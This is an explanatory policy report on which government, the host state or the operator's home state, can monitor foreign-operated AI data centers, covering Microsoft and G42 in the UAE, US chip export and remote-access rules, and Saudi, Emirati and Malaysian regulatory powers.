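# Host-state jurisdiction over foreign-operated AI data centers

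## Who builds, runs and uses a foreign-operated AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of specialised chips for training AI models or running them for users. Many such facilities are in one country but run by a company from another. The host state is the country where the facility is located. The home state is the country where the operating company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. When Microsoft runs servers in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the host state and the United States is the home state. Both governments may want to know what the computing there is for, and it is not obvious which of them has the right or the means to find out.

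Foreign involvement in data centers is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and finds that 537 of them involved another country's government or companies. US companies operated about half of the total by investment value. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, but investment has continued since. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion in the region by 2030, even though the Iran war had raised doubts about the Gulf's technology ambitions.

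### The layers of a data center

An AI data center needs land, electric power, and a building with cooling, backup power and guards. The building houses the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which provide compute, the processing capacity for training or running AI models. An operator runs the servers or sells cloud service from them, and may own neither the building nor the chips. The largest operators are the hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centers in many countries. Tenants rent space or compute. The developer is whoever made the AI model that runs on the chips. This may be the tenant or another company whose model the tenant uses.

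Each layer can have a different nationality, so a data center often has no single nationality. Brookings (2026) examines national dependence separately for energy, hardware, networks, data, models and applications. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes an Oxford study that likewise treated the location of the machines, the cloud company and the chip maker as separate aspects of control.

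Microsoft's Azure cloud business in the UAE is a good example. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud group, announced 200 megawatts of new data center capacity there, which G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is to deliver. In a joint release carried by Zawya, the companies said they expected the capacity to start coming online before the end of 2026.

Khazna's data centers stand on Emirati-owned land, but the buildings are partly foreign-owned. S&P Global (2025) traces the company to 2012, when Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investment firm, funded it and held both a majority stake and the land on which Khazna had built. G42 is now the majority owner. In March 2025 the Emirati telecoms group e& left, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity investor, took minority stakes, according to Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and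 Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025). Silver Lake also owns part of G42, as MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* notes. Microsoft, which rents from Khazna, is another part-owner of G42. It has invested $1.5 billion in the company, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the G42 board in 2024, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

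The chips are American-designed, and Microsoft needs licences from the US Commerce Department to ship them. Microsoft (2025) reported that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Licences issued in September 2025 allow it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in chips that include Nvidia's newer GB300. Shipping them all would nearly quadruple Microsoft's stock. These figures cover Microsoft's data centers across the country, so they do not show how many chips are in Khazna's facilities. The dependence on American designs extends well beyond Microsoft. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU information.

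Sources define "operator" differently. MEED calls Khazna one of the region's largest data center operators, while Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it either ran the facility or provided cloud services from it, so one building could have both an Emirati and an American operator. Monitoring should focus on the company that runs the servers, because it holds the control plane, the software it uses to allocate, configure and supervise the machines. In that sense, Microsoft operates its Azure capacity and Khazna is the landlord.

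A data center's tenants can have customers of their own. Equinix, an American data center company, leases space in Khazna's facilities in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and has its own customers. Microsoft (2024) announced that First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest bank, would move its computing to Azure and use a "sovereign controls" platform that Core42, another G42 subsidiary, had built on top of Azure. If any of the bank's work runs in a Khazna hall, one G42 company is Microsoft's landlord and another manages the bank's controls on Azure.

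Model developers are the top layer. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer its own models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, as well as models from open-source providers, which could be based in any country.

### Territory, nationality and the power to enforce

Because a foreign-operated data center involves people and companies of several nationalities, more than one government can claim authority over what happens there. A state can claim territorial jurisdiction over what happens on its soil and nationality jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The UAE can regulate Microsoft's servers in Abu Dhabi because they are on its territory, and the United States can regulate Microsoft because it is an American company.

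The host state's claim to regulate a data center on its territory and the home state's claim to regulate the company that operates it both rest on familiar legal principles. In 2021 a United Nations group of government experts reaffirmed that states have jurisdiction over the information and communications infrastructure in their territory, which they exercise by making policy and law for it and by protecting it from threats. The Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential summary of the rules by American lawyers, recognizes both territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* quotes its wording on nationality, which allows a state to regulate "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". Under the Restatement, a state may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial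 effect inside the state or harms its nationals. A third country could therefore try to regulate a model that was trained in Abu Dhabi and used to attack that country's hospitals.

A state's power to enforce rules is much narrower than its power to make them. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, eight Turks died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction, but the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927, in a judgment that WorldCourts reproduces. The court held that international law leaves states wide discretion to apply their laws to persons, property and acts abroad. It also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

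States now have less freedom to regulate than that ruling gave them. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) explains that state practice has moved towards requiring a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever it regulates, typically territory or nationality. The ruling's restriction of enforcement to a state's own territory still holds.

If the United States required US cloud companies to report every large training run on their machines anywhere in the world, the nationality principle would support the rule. The US government could enforce it on its own territory by fining Microsoft or demanding records from the company's headquarters in Redmond. It could not send inspectors into a data center in Abu Dhabi unless the UAE agreed. End-use checks, in which export officials visit a site to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyer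 declared and are being used for the declared purpose, also depend on the host state's consent.

The UAE, by contrast, can pass its own reporting rule, send officials into the data center and, as a last resort, cut off the electricity. But it cannot search an office in Redmond, so it has to get any records held there from Microsoft or ask the US government for help. A local subsidiary eases this problem a little, because the host state can regulate it as a domestic company, but the parent remains under the home state's jurisdiction.

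The territorial limit also matters less for a cloud company than it did for a ship. If Microsoft's staff in the United States can reach the control plane, an order to them can within minutes change what a server in Abu Dhabi does, without any American official leaving the country. The staff might not carry out that order if the UAE objected. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that a jurisdictional claim does not by itself give a government control, which also depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

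### Three levels of monitoring

"Monitoring" a data center can mean anything from counting boxes to reading a customer's files. Three levels are worth keeping apart.

Facility monitoring establishes what hardware is present, but even a perfect inventory does not show who is using it. At one of Microsoft's sites in the UAE, monitoring would show whether the chips that Washington licensed are in the racks and whether any have been removed. An inspector checking a licence for 60,400 A100 equivalents should expect to find far fewer physical chips, because each newer chip, such as a GB300, counts as several A100s.

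Operators fill that gap by monitoring customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. First Abu Dhabi Bank would pass easily, but a trading company that registered in Dubai last month and wants several thousand GPUs would need a closer look. The check might reveal that the company's owner is a Chinese AI developer to which Nvidia could not lawfully sell the same chips. A physical inspection would miss this because every processor would still be in its place.

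Workload monitoring establishes what customers run on the hardware. The bank might use its share of Azure to answer account-holders' questions with an OpenAI model or to train a model of its own, and its name and ownership papers would be the same in both cases. Workload monitoring could distinguish between the two, and it need not involve reading anyone's data. For example, a record that one customer kept thousands of chips busy on a single job for two months would suggest training. To learn which model the customer trained, or what the model can do, a government would need more intrusive monitoring, which would expose more confidential information.

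Governments want this information for several reasons, and how much detail they need depends on the reason. Washington's most immediate reason is export control. The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reports an American concern that advanced chips will evade the controls and end up with rivals such as China. Facility monitoring addresses the smuggling of chips out of the building, but customer checks are needed to address rivals who rent the chips where they are.

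The host state has its own security interest in knowing who uses its data centers. The United Nations experts wrote that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A host whose data centers might be used to attack a neighbour therefore has reason to ask who the customers are and, if it suspects misuse, what they are running. The experts also wrote that evidence that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute the attack to that state. This reduces the legal risk to a host that does not know how its data centers are used, though it would presumably still prefer to know.

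A domestic bank regulator or privacy authority needs to know where sensitive data is stored and who can access it. That need supports more oversight by the host, but it equally supports preventing a foreign government from inspecting workloads. G42 and Microsoft offered a sovereign cloud for customers with these concerns. Such a service uses legal and technical limits to keep a customer state's data under that state's control. Data Center Dynamics reported that the offer would let the UAE's public sector and regulated industries use Azure while complying with local privacy rules. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also sell sovereignty products, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

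An international agreement on AI development would require the most information. If governments agreed that no one could train a model above a certain size without outside checks, a chip inventory would show how much training a given site could support, and a customer list would narrow down who might be doing it. Verifying compliance would also require workload records. The operator is the obvious party to keep them, and Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about cloud providers, suggest that operators could both keep records and verify AI companies' commitments on compute. Operators would still have to report to some government.

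### Four positions on who should monitor

Under home-state monitoring, the operator's own government monitors the servers through the company's headquarters. Under host-state monitoring, the government of the country where the servers are located inspects them and sets the reporting rules, as it would for any other industry in its territory. Under shared monitoring, both governments rely on an assurance agreement, such as the one Microsoft and G42 concluded in 2024. These agreements contain commitments on security, customers and exports that companies or governments accept as a condition for placing advanced chips abroad. Under legal separation, the parties place some of the computing outside the ordinary jurisdiction of one of the two states, either in a sovereign cloud or in a data embassy, which is a facility in one country governed wholly or partly by another country's law.

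## The case for monitoring by the operator's home state

The home state can give orders to the company that already holds the information. Microsoft has to know which customers rented its machines in Abu Dhabi, and for how long, to bill them. The UAE would need inspectors or a reporting system to learn this, whereas the US government could demand the records in Redmond. One American rule could also cover every country where Microsoft operates, so a customer it turned away in Abu Dhabi could not try again at its data centers in Malaysia. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets American authorities demand files that American cloud companies store abroad.

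If the home state finds a violation, it can also require the operator to act on it. If officials in Abu Dhabi discovered a forbidden training run in a data center operated by Microsoft, and Microsoft refused to help, they could cut the power, but every other customer in the hall would lose service too. Microsoft could stop that one customer's job from the control plane and leave the rest running.

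### Cloud companies as record-keepers and enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments could regulate AI developers through their cloud providers. The approach is modeled on banks, which verify customers' identities and keep records that help governments trace illicit money, and on airlines, which check passengers and sometimes refuse to let them board. Because the most advanced AI models need enormous amounts of compute, a similar system for the cloud could focus on a few very large customers.

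The paper proposes four jobs for the cloud company. It would protect its data centers against model theft. It would keep high-level records of who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a harmful system back to a customer. It would verify customers' identities and some of their claims, for instance that a training run had stayed below a legal limit. In some cases it would also enforce the rules, by refusing compute to a developer without a required licence or by disabling a system that began behaving like a computer worm.

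Operators already have much of the evidence that monitoring requires, including billing records and basic technical data about how their hardware is running. Heim and colleagues argue that an operator could probably use these to tell whether a job is large-scale training or the everyday running of a finished model, and how much compute it has used. An operator could not establish details such as what data a model had learned from, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. For these cases, they hope to use confidential computing, in which protected hardware might let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the work. That needed more research, as did methods for catching customers who disguise one kind of job as another.

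The proposal does not cover services that sell access to a finished model, because they fall outside the paper's definition of a compute provider. It would therefore not cover First Abu Dhabi Bank's questions to an OpenAI model on Azure. A company that trains models on its own machines is a harder case, because it is both the record-keeper and the customer. Heim and colleagues insist that such a company should not escape the rules by labelling the work internal, but someone outside the company would have to check.

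These are strong reasons to work through operators, but they only partly support monitoring by the home state, since a host could demand the same records from the same company. The home state's advantage is its authority over the parent company, which is broader than the host's authority over a local subsidiary.

The United States had begun moving toward such monitoring when the paper appeared. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement. They also warned that it would work only if many countries adopted it, because developers could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. American providers might also lose business abroad, including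 from foreign governments that did not want their cloud use to be subject to American reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How much foreign computing American companies operate

The usefulness of home-state monitoring depends on the share of computing that the home state's companies run. Richardson and colleagues built their dataset of 775 projects to estimate that share. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask about each of 193 countries, found projects in 123 of them, and manually checked everything they recorded. Their standard question asked about "sovereign compute projects", with data centers, supercomputers and partnerships with large companies as examples, so it may have turned up national prestige projects more readily than ordinary commercial cloud sites.

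To identify operators, the researchers started with a list of well-known cloud companies, treated each as an operator by default, and then reviewed every case. They excluded companies that had only lent money or supplied hardware. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used reported investment, about $360 billion in total, as a proxy for compute. This proxy is accurate only if each dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, but construction wages differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

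| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but those projects were large. The US share of investment would stay at 48 percent if none of the unidentified operators in the last row were American, and rise to 84 percent if all of them were. For AI projects, the range is 56 to 81 percent. Even the low figures give Washington more leverage than any other government has outside its own territory. But the missing operators are also a practical problem, because the public record does not show the operator's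 home state for about half the projects.

The American share may also overstate how much the US government could learn. The researchers' list of American cloud companies includes Equinix, which rents out space in data centers and does not see its tenants' workloads the way Microsoft sees its customers'. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese operators are probably undercounted because public information about them is scarce.

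If an operator's home state should monitor its data centers abroad, then China should monitor those run by Chinese companies. Chinese companies were the only source of investment linked to a known operator in eight countries, while American companies were the only source in 26. The Chinese projects were concentrated in places such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. China also has laws that compel its companies to hand over data wherever they store it. An American official who supports home-state monitoring for Microsoft in Abu Dhabi would have to accept it for a Chinese cloud company in Zambia, or defend American monitoring on grounds other than the operator's nationality.

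### From chip licences to data centers

US export rules have come closest to putting home-state monitoring into practice, although they began by controlling goods. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS closed loopholes and added countries and products a year later. The government judged individual shipments. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Heim gave the example of the UAE, where Microsoft needed one licence to equip a data center and G42 needed another if it wanted to import a different company's chip.

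An export licence gives the government leverage only until the chips leave, after which it relies on the buyer to keep its promises. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) shifted the focus from the shipment to the recipient. From October 2024, a data center that met certain conditions could become a "validated end user". Suppliers could then send it almost every controlled item a data center needs without separate licences, except for a category of military goods. The operator had a continuing reason to comply because it could lose this valuable status.

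The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. Published in the last week of the Biden administration, it would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also split the validated end-user program by nationality. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or 18 allied countries could apply for "universal" status. Most others could apply only for "national" status. A government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, described universal status as a single authorization to build data centers around the world, except in Macau and a group of arms-embargoed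 countries that includes China. The company still had to limit how much of its computing power it placed in different regions.

Under those terms, if Microsoft and G42 had run identical servers in neighbouring halls in Abu Dhabi, only Microsoft would have qualified for the worldwide authorization. No earlier US chip rule had relied so openly on the operator's home state. The rule was never tested in practice. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

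The US government went back to case-by-case decisions, including Microsoft's September 2025 licences for the UAE and an easing of the rules for that country in July 2026. It also kept tightening the controls on Chinese companies outside China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 into China, but kept the presumption for Chinese companies' operations in third countries. Guidance issued on May 31 stated that Chinese companies could not avoid the controls by buying chips through overseas subsidiaries, as reported in The American Bazaar's *US expands AI chip restrictions on Chinese firms overseas* (2026).

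Chinese developers could still rent chips they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 for its office in Singapore could therefore use thousands of them in another company's data center nearby. The chips' seller had any licence it needed, the chips stayed where they were, and no American rule required the data center to refuse the developer.

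### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government narrowed that opening on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

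Its central provision is § 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The data center can be anywhere in the world. BIS decides on applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt.

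Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask who the customers are. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centers to investigate whether a customer is directly or indirectly Chinese-owned. In effect, the government has made know-your-customer checks a condition of supply.

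"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the US measure of chip power: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same processing speed, because TPP doesn't measure memory. With newer chips, it takes far fewer to reach the threshold. Microsoft has licences to ship Nvidia's GB300 to the UAE, and Nvidia's specifications list each GPU at about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. Two hundred of these GPUs reach the threshold, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72,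 so three full racks exceed it.

The limit is low compared with the needs of frontier training. Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for a single model. A customer with 760 H100s, running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, would need more than ten years to perform that many. A Chinese company that trained a frontier model in one foreign data center would therefore far exceed the limit. The limit is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year under its small-quantity exception, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. This comparison is loose because the Diffusion Rule's figure covered purchases, while the new limit covers access.

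Suppose that a Japanese company orders 2,000 H100s and tells its supplier that it will rent 1,000 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The supplier needs a licence because the subsidiary's parent is in China and the rented chips' combined TPP, about 15.8 million, is over the threshold. Splitting these chips equally between Tokyo and Osaka would bring each site under the threshold, at about 7.9 million, but the two would be counted together if they were "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies to comment on how the government adds up compute across sites, which suggests that the boundary is still unclear.

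The rule would also require the Japanese company itself to obtain a licence if it bought the chips for local customers and signed up the Chinese developer a year later, even though the chips had not moved. The company could not avoid the rule by building a few American chips into a largely foreign-made system, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

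The second main part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to be used for diverting chips to China. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. A supplier can thus send chips to Microsoft in Malaysia without the new country licence, but needs one to send them to a Malaysian cloud company. The exemption covers only the country licence, so § 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft rented more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer.

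This exemption revives, for five countries, the Diffusion Rule's idea that having an American parent company is a reason to trust an operator. That makes some sense, because Washington can demand Microsoft's records and fine it in the United States. But the exemption rests on a judgement about the company made in advance, and a monthly report on deliveries would not show who was using the chips.

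### What the American rules do not monitor

The rules since 2022 have focused mainly on Chinese-owned customers. An operator that follows § 744.24 will know a good deal about which customers are Chinese-owned and how many chips those customers can use. It need not tell the US government what an Emirati bank, a Brazilian start-up or an American AI company is running. If any of them trained a model that could help design a biological weapon, the operator could comply fully with the rule without reporting it.

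The exemption for recommender systems does require some attention to workloads. A Chinese shopping company might rent 2,000 chips to choose which products to show its users, then use half of them at night to train a language model. The operator would need some way to notice this to rely on the exemption safely. Detecting such a change would be similar to the workload classification that Heim and colleagues proposed, but telling a recommender from other AI systems requires a finer distinction than telling training from everyday use. The provision covers a small set of customers and is much narrower than a general duty to report large training runs.

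A home state might still be able to do more. The US government could use the same authority over American companies to require reports on every customer above some amount of compute, and the operators could supply much of the information. It is less certain that the government would choose to, because it promotes these companies as well as regulating them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. A reporting duty that frightened away Microsoft's foreign customers would work against that aim.

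The November rule also reaches well beyond home-state authority. In the Japanese case, the seller might be American, but the company that later signs up the Chinese customer is not, and neither is the customer. Washington's claim over that second transaction rests on the American technology in the chips. This claim helps the United States reach operators that Richardson and colleagues would classify as domestic or could not identify. It is harder to enforce, though, because a Japanese company may have no American office to fine. The main sanction would be to stop selling the company chips, which works only while it needs more.

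### Objections to legislating for another state's territory

China's government objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry complained that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

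The American law professor William Dodge had earlier answered a similar complaint, made in a Chinese foreign ministry report of February 2023. In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, he pointed out that China applies its own laws abroad on the same grounds that it criticizes the United States for using. This is a fair reply to China, but a weaker one to Malaysia or Thailand, whose companies now need American permission for some of the business they do at home.

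The complaint against US chip controls is weaker when a chip is being exported than when it is already abroad. States have a generally recognized right to control exports from their own territory, as the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes, so the United States can easily defend refusing to let a chip leave California. It is harder to defend controlling a chip that a Malaysian company bought two years ago and now rents to a Chinese customer in Johor, because the company, the customer and the chip are all outside the United States. American officials would have to argue that the chip's origin, or the threat to US security, amounts to the genuine connection that international practice tends to require. Völkerrechtsblog's larger concern is political. Officials in Washington set the conditions for other countries' technological development, and the companies affected have no formal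 say in those decisions.

A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai raises a related objection to an earlier American proposal. In the researcher's reading, a project that bought more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed US approval before it could seek an export licence, and the applicant would have had to disclose sensitive details such as the data center's specific purpose. The researcher calls this "one-way transparency". The criticism applies to home-state monitoring in general. Washington would learn who was using a data center in Abu Dhabi, but the arrangement would not require it to tell the UAE, even if the customer were planning to attack an Emirati hospital. A duty to share information with the host would address part of the objection, but the home state would still decide what to look for.

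The United States needs the host states' help in any case. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. It would not need these threats if company records were enough to catch every violation. A front company can give its cloud provider false ownership papers, and a smuggler will not file a monthly report. Catching them may require customs officers, company registries and police, which in Malaysia are under the Malaysian government's control.

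## The case for monitoring by the host state, and Malaysia's experience

Only the host state may send officials into a data center without another government's consent. If Malaysia passed a law requiring inspections, its officials could visit a site in Johor, the southern state where much of the country's data center industry is clustered, and bring the police if the operator refused to let them in.

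The host's authority also covers every operator on its territory. If an American, a Chinese and a Malaysian company rent halls in the same building in Johor, one Malaysian law can apply to all three, whereas home-state monitoring would split oversight of the building among three governments. The host should also find it easier to learn who the operators are, because someone had to apply to a government for the land and electricity. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator of about half the projects in their dataset from public information.

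The host also keeps its leverage after the chips arrive. A data center needs electricity every day and cannot move to another country, so the host can add conditions years later.

The main weakness of monitoring by the host state is the host's economic interest in the industry. According to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026), data centers and cloud services made up nearly 44 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026. A government that depends so heavily on an industry has good reason not to question its customers closely, particularly when Indonesia is near Johor and wants the same investment. The US government also promotes the cloud companies it regulates, but its rules would still apply if Microsoft moved its data centers to Indonesia.

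### The host's legal levers

Most host governments already collect some information about data centers through ordinary permits. Each permit answers a different question.

| Legal lever | What the host can learn | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Land and planning approval | Location, developer and size of the building | Who will rent the space |
| Electricity connection and metering | Maximum demand and actual consumption | Whose machines use the power, and for what |
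| Company registration | Directors, registered shareholders and parent company | Concealed owners and the company's customers |
| Import declaration or permit | Importer, type of chip and quantity | Where the chips go after they clear customs |
| Export permit | Chips that a company declares it is sending abroad | Smuggled chips, and foreign customers who use chips remotely |
| Cloud or cybersecurity licence | Operator, security measures and any records the licence requires | Anything outside the licence conditions |
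| Inspection or search | Hardware on the site and records kept there | Records held abroad and the content of encrypted work |

These levers are much more useful in combination. An inspector who counts 7,000 chips in a hall has learned little without knowing how many there ought to be. That number comes from a simple calculation:

expected stock = imports − permitted exports − recorded disposals.

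If a company has imported 10,000 chips, exported 1,000 with a permit and scrapped none, the inspector should find 9,000. If the inspector finds only 7,000, the company has to explain where the other 2,000 went. The government cannot calculate how many chips should be there if it has recorded only the exports.

Combining the records takes some administrative effort because different offices usually hold them. In Malaysia, the states handle land, while the federal government handles customs, company registration and investment approval. A data center's landlord may also have signed all the planning papers while a tenant imported all the chips.

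Land, electricity and import records support only facility monitoring. Customer and workload monitoring matters most to AI governance, but it is where the host state has the least leverage. The host has to require records from the operator, and if the operator keeps them abroad, the host may have to threaten the operator's local business to get them.

### Saudi and Emirati powers over foreign operators

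Saudi Arabia and the UAE already regulate foreign cloud companies, mainly to protect data and networks. The Saudi rules apply more directly to the operator. The kingdom's communications regulator first issued its Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework in 2018 and has since revised it. The framework requires a company to register if it controls data centers in the kingdom and uses them to provide cloud services. Registered companies must tell the regulator the location and main features of those data centers, and the foreign countries where they store or process Saudi customers' data.

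The framework stated that cloud companies had no duty to monitor their systems continuously for unlawful content, although they had to remove such content when the regulator ordered them to. The provision concerned things like illegal files, and its drafters were presumably not thinking about training runs. It still shows that a registration system can fall far short of workload monitoring.

A second Saudi regulator, the National Cybersecurity Authority, issued its Cloud Cybersecurity Controls in 2020. These apply to companies that provide cloud services to government bodies and to private operators of critical infrastructure. They include requirements on access rights, security logs and where the provider keeps its systems, and the authority can assess whether a provider complies. The controls would therefore give a Saudi official a legal basis for requesting logs after an attack on a ministry's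 cloud account, but not for finding out whether a foreign start-up was training a dangerous model.

The UAE regulates operators more through their customers. Its Information Assurance Regulation of 2020 imposes security controls on government bodies and on organisations that the authorities consider critical, and both must manage the risks from their suppliers, including cloud companies. In Dubai, a cloud company needs certification from the Dubai Electronic Security Center before it can serve the emirate's government. Financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own civil and commercial law, including data protection law, but federal criminal law still applies inside them.

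Suppose Microsoft rented 5,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and another 5,000 in the UAE to a French start-up with no government customers. The Saudi regulator would learn from registration that Microsoft controlled a data center and where it was. In the UAE, officials would have a reason under the Information Assurance Regulation to examine Microsoft's service to a ministry or a critical bank, but the regulation would not cover the start-up's contract. Both governments would need a further power to learn that the start-up existed and what it was training.

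The Gulf governments also have leverage through ownership. Emirati state-linked investors own much of Khazna, Microsoft's landlord, and a landlord can write a right of entry into a lease. This might get an inspector into the data hall without a new law, though it would not give the landlord access to Microsoft's control plane. Saudi Arabia has also moved toward less host-state control, with plans for data embassies that would place some facilities partly under foreign law.

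### Malaysia's permit for chips leaving the country

Malaysia is the best place to see what a host state can and cannot find out, because American pressure forced its government to explain its powers in public. The country approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to government figures reported by Xinhua. About half of existing capacity serves the Chinese market, according to local industry estimates cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

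Malaysia introduced its main control on AI chips on July 14, 2025. A company now needs a permit to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin from or through Malaysia. Transhipment means moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to their destination. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issues the permits under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export-control law.

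When the ministry announced the requirement, it relied on section 12 of the Act, a catch-all clause for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The clause requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item out of the country if the company knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item or use it for a restricted activity. The ministry presented this as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

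A Johor company that wants to ship 500 H100s to a buyer in Shenzhen on August 1 needs a permit, and under the catch-all clause it would have to give notice by July 2. Officials could use the month to look into the buyer and ask how the company acquired the chips. If the company described the chips as ordinary computer parts, it would commit a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967, but customs officers would have to notice the false description.

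The permit does not apply to chips entering Malaysia. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry confirmed in November 2026 that importing AI chips still required neither a permit nor a licence. Importers do file customs declarations, so the government has some record of what came in. But a declaration made to calculate tax may describe a shipment only as servers, which is too little detail to work out how many advanced chips should be in a particular building.

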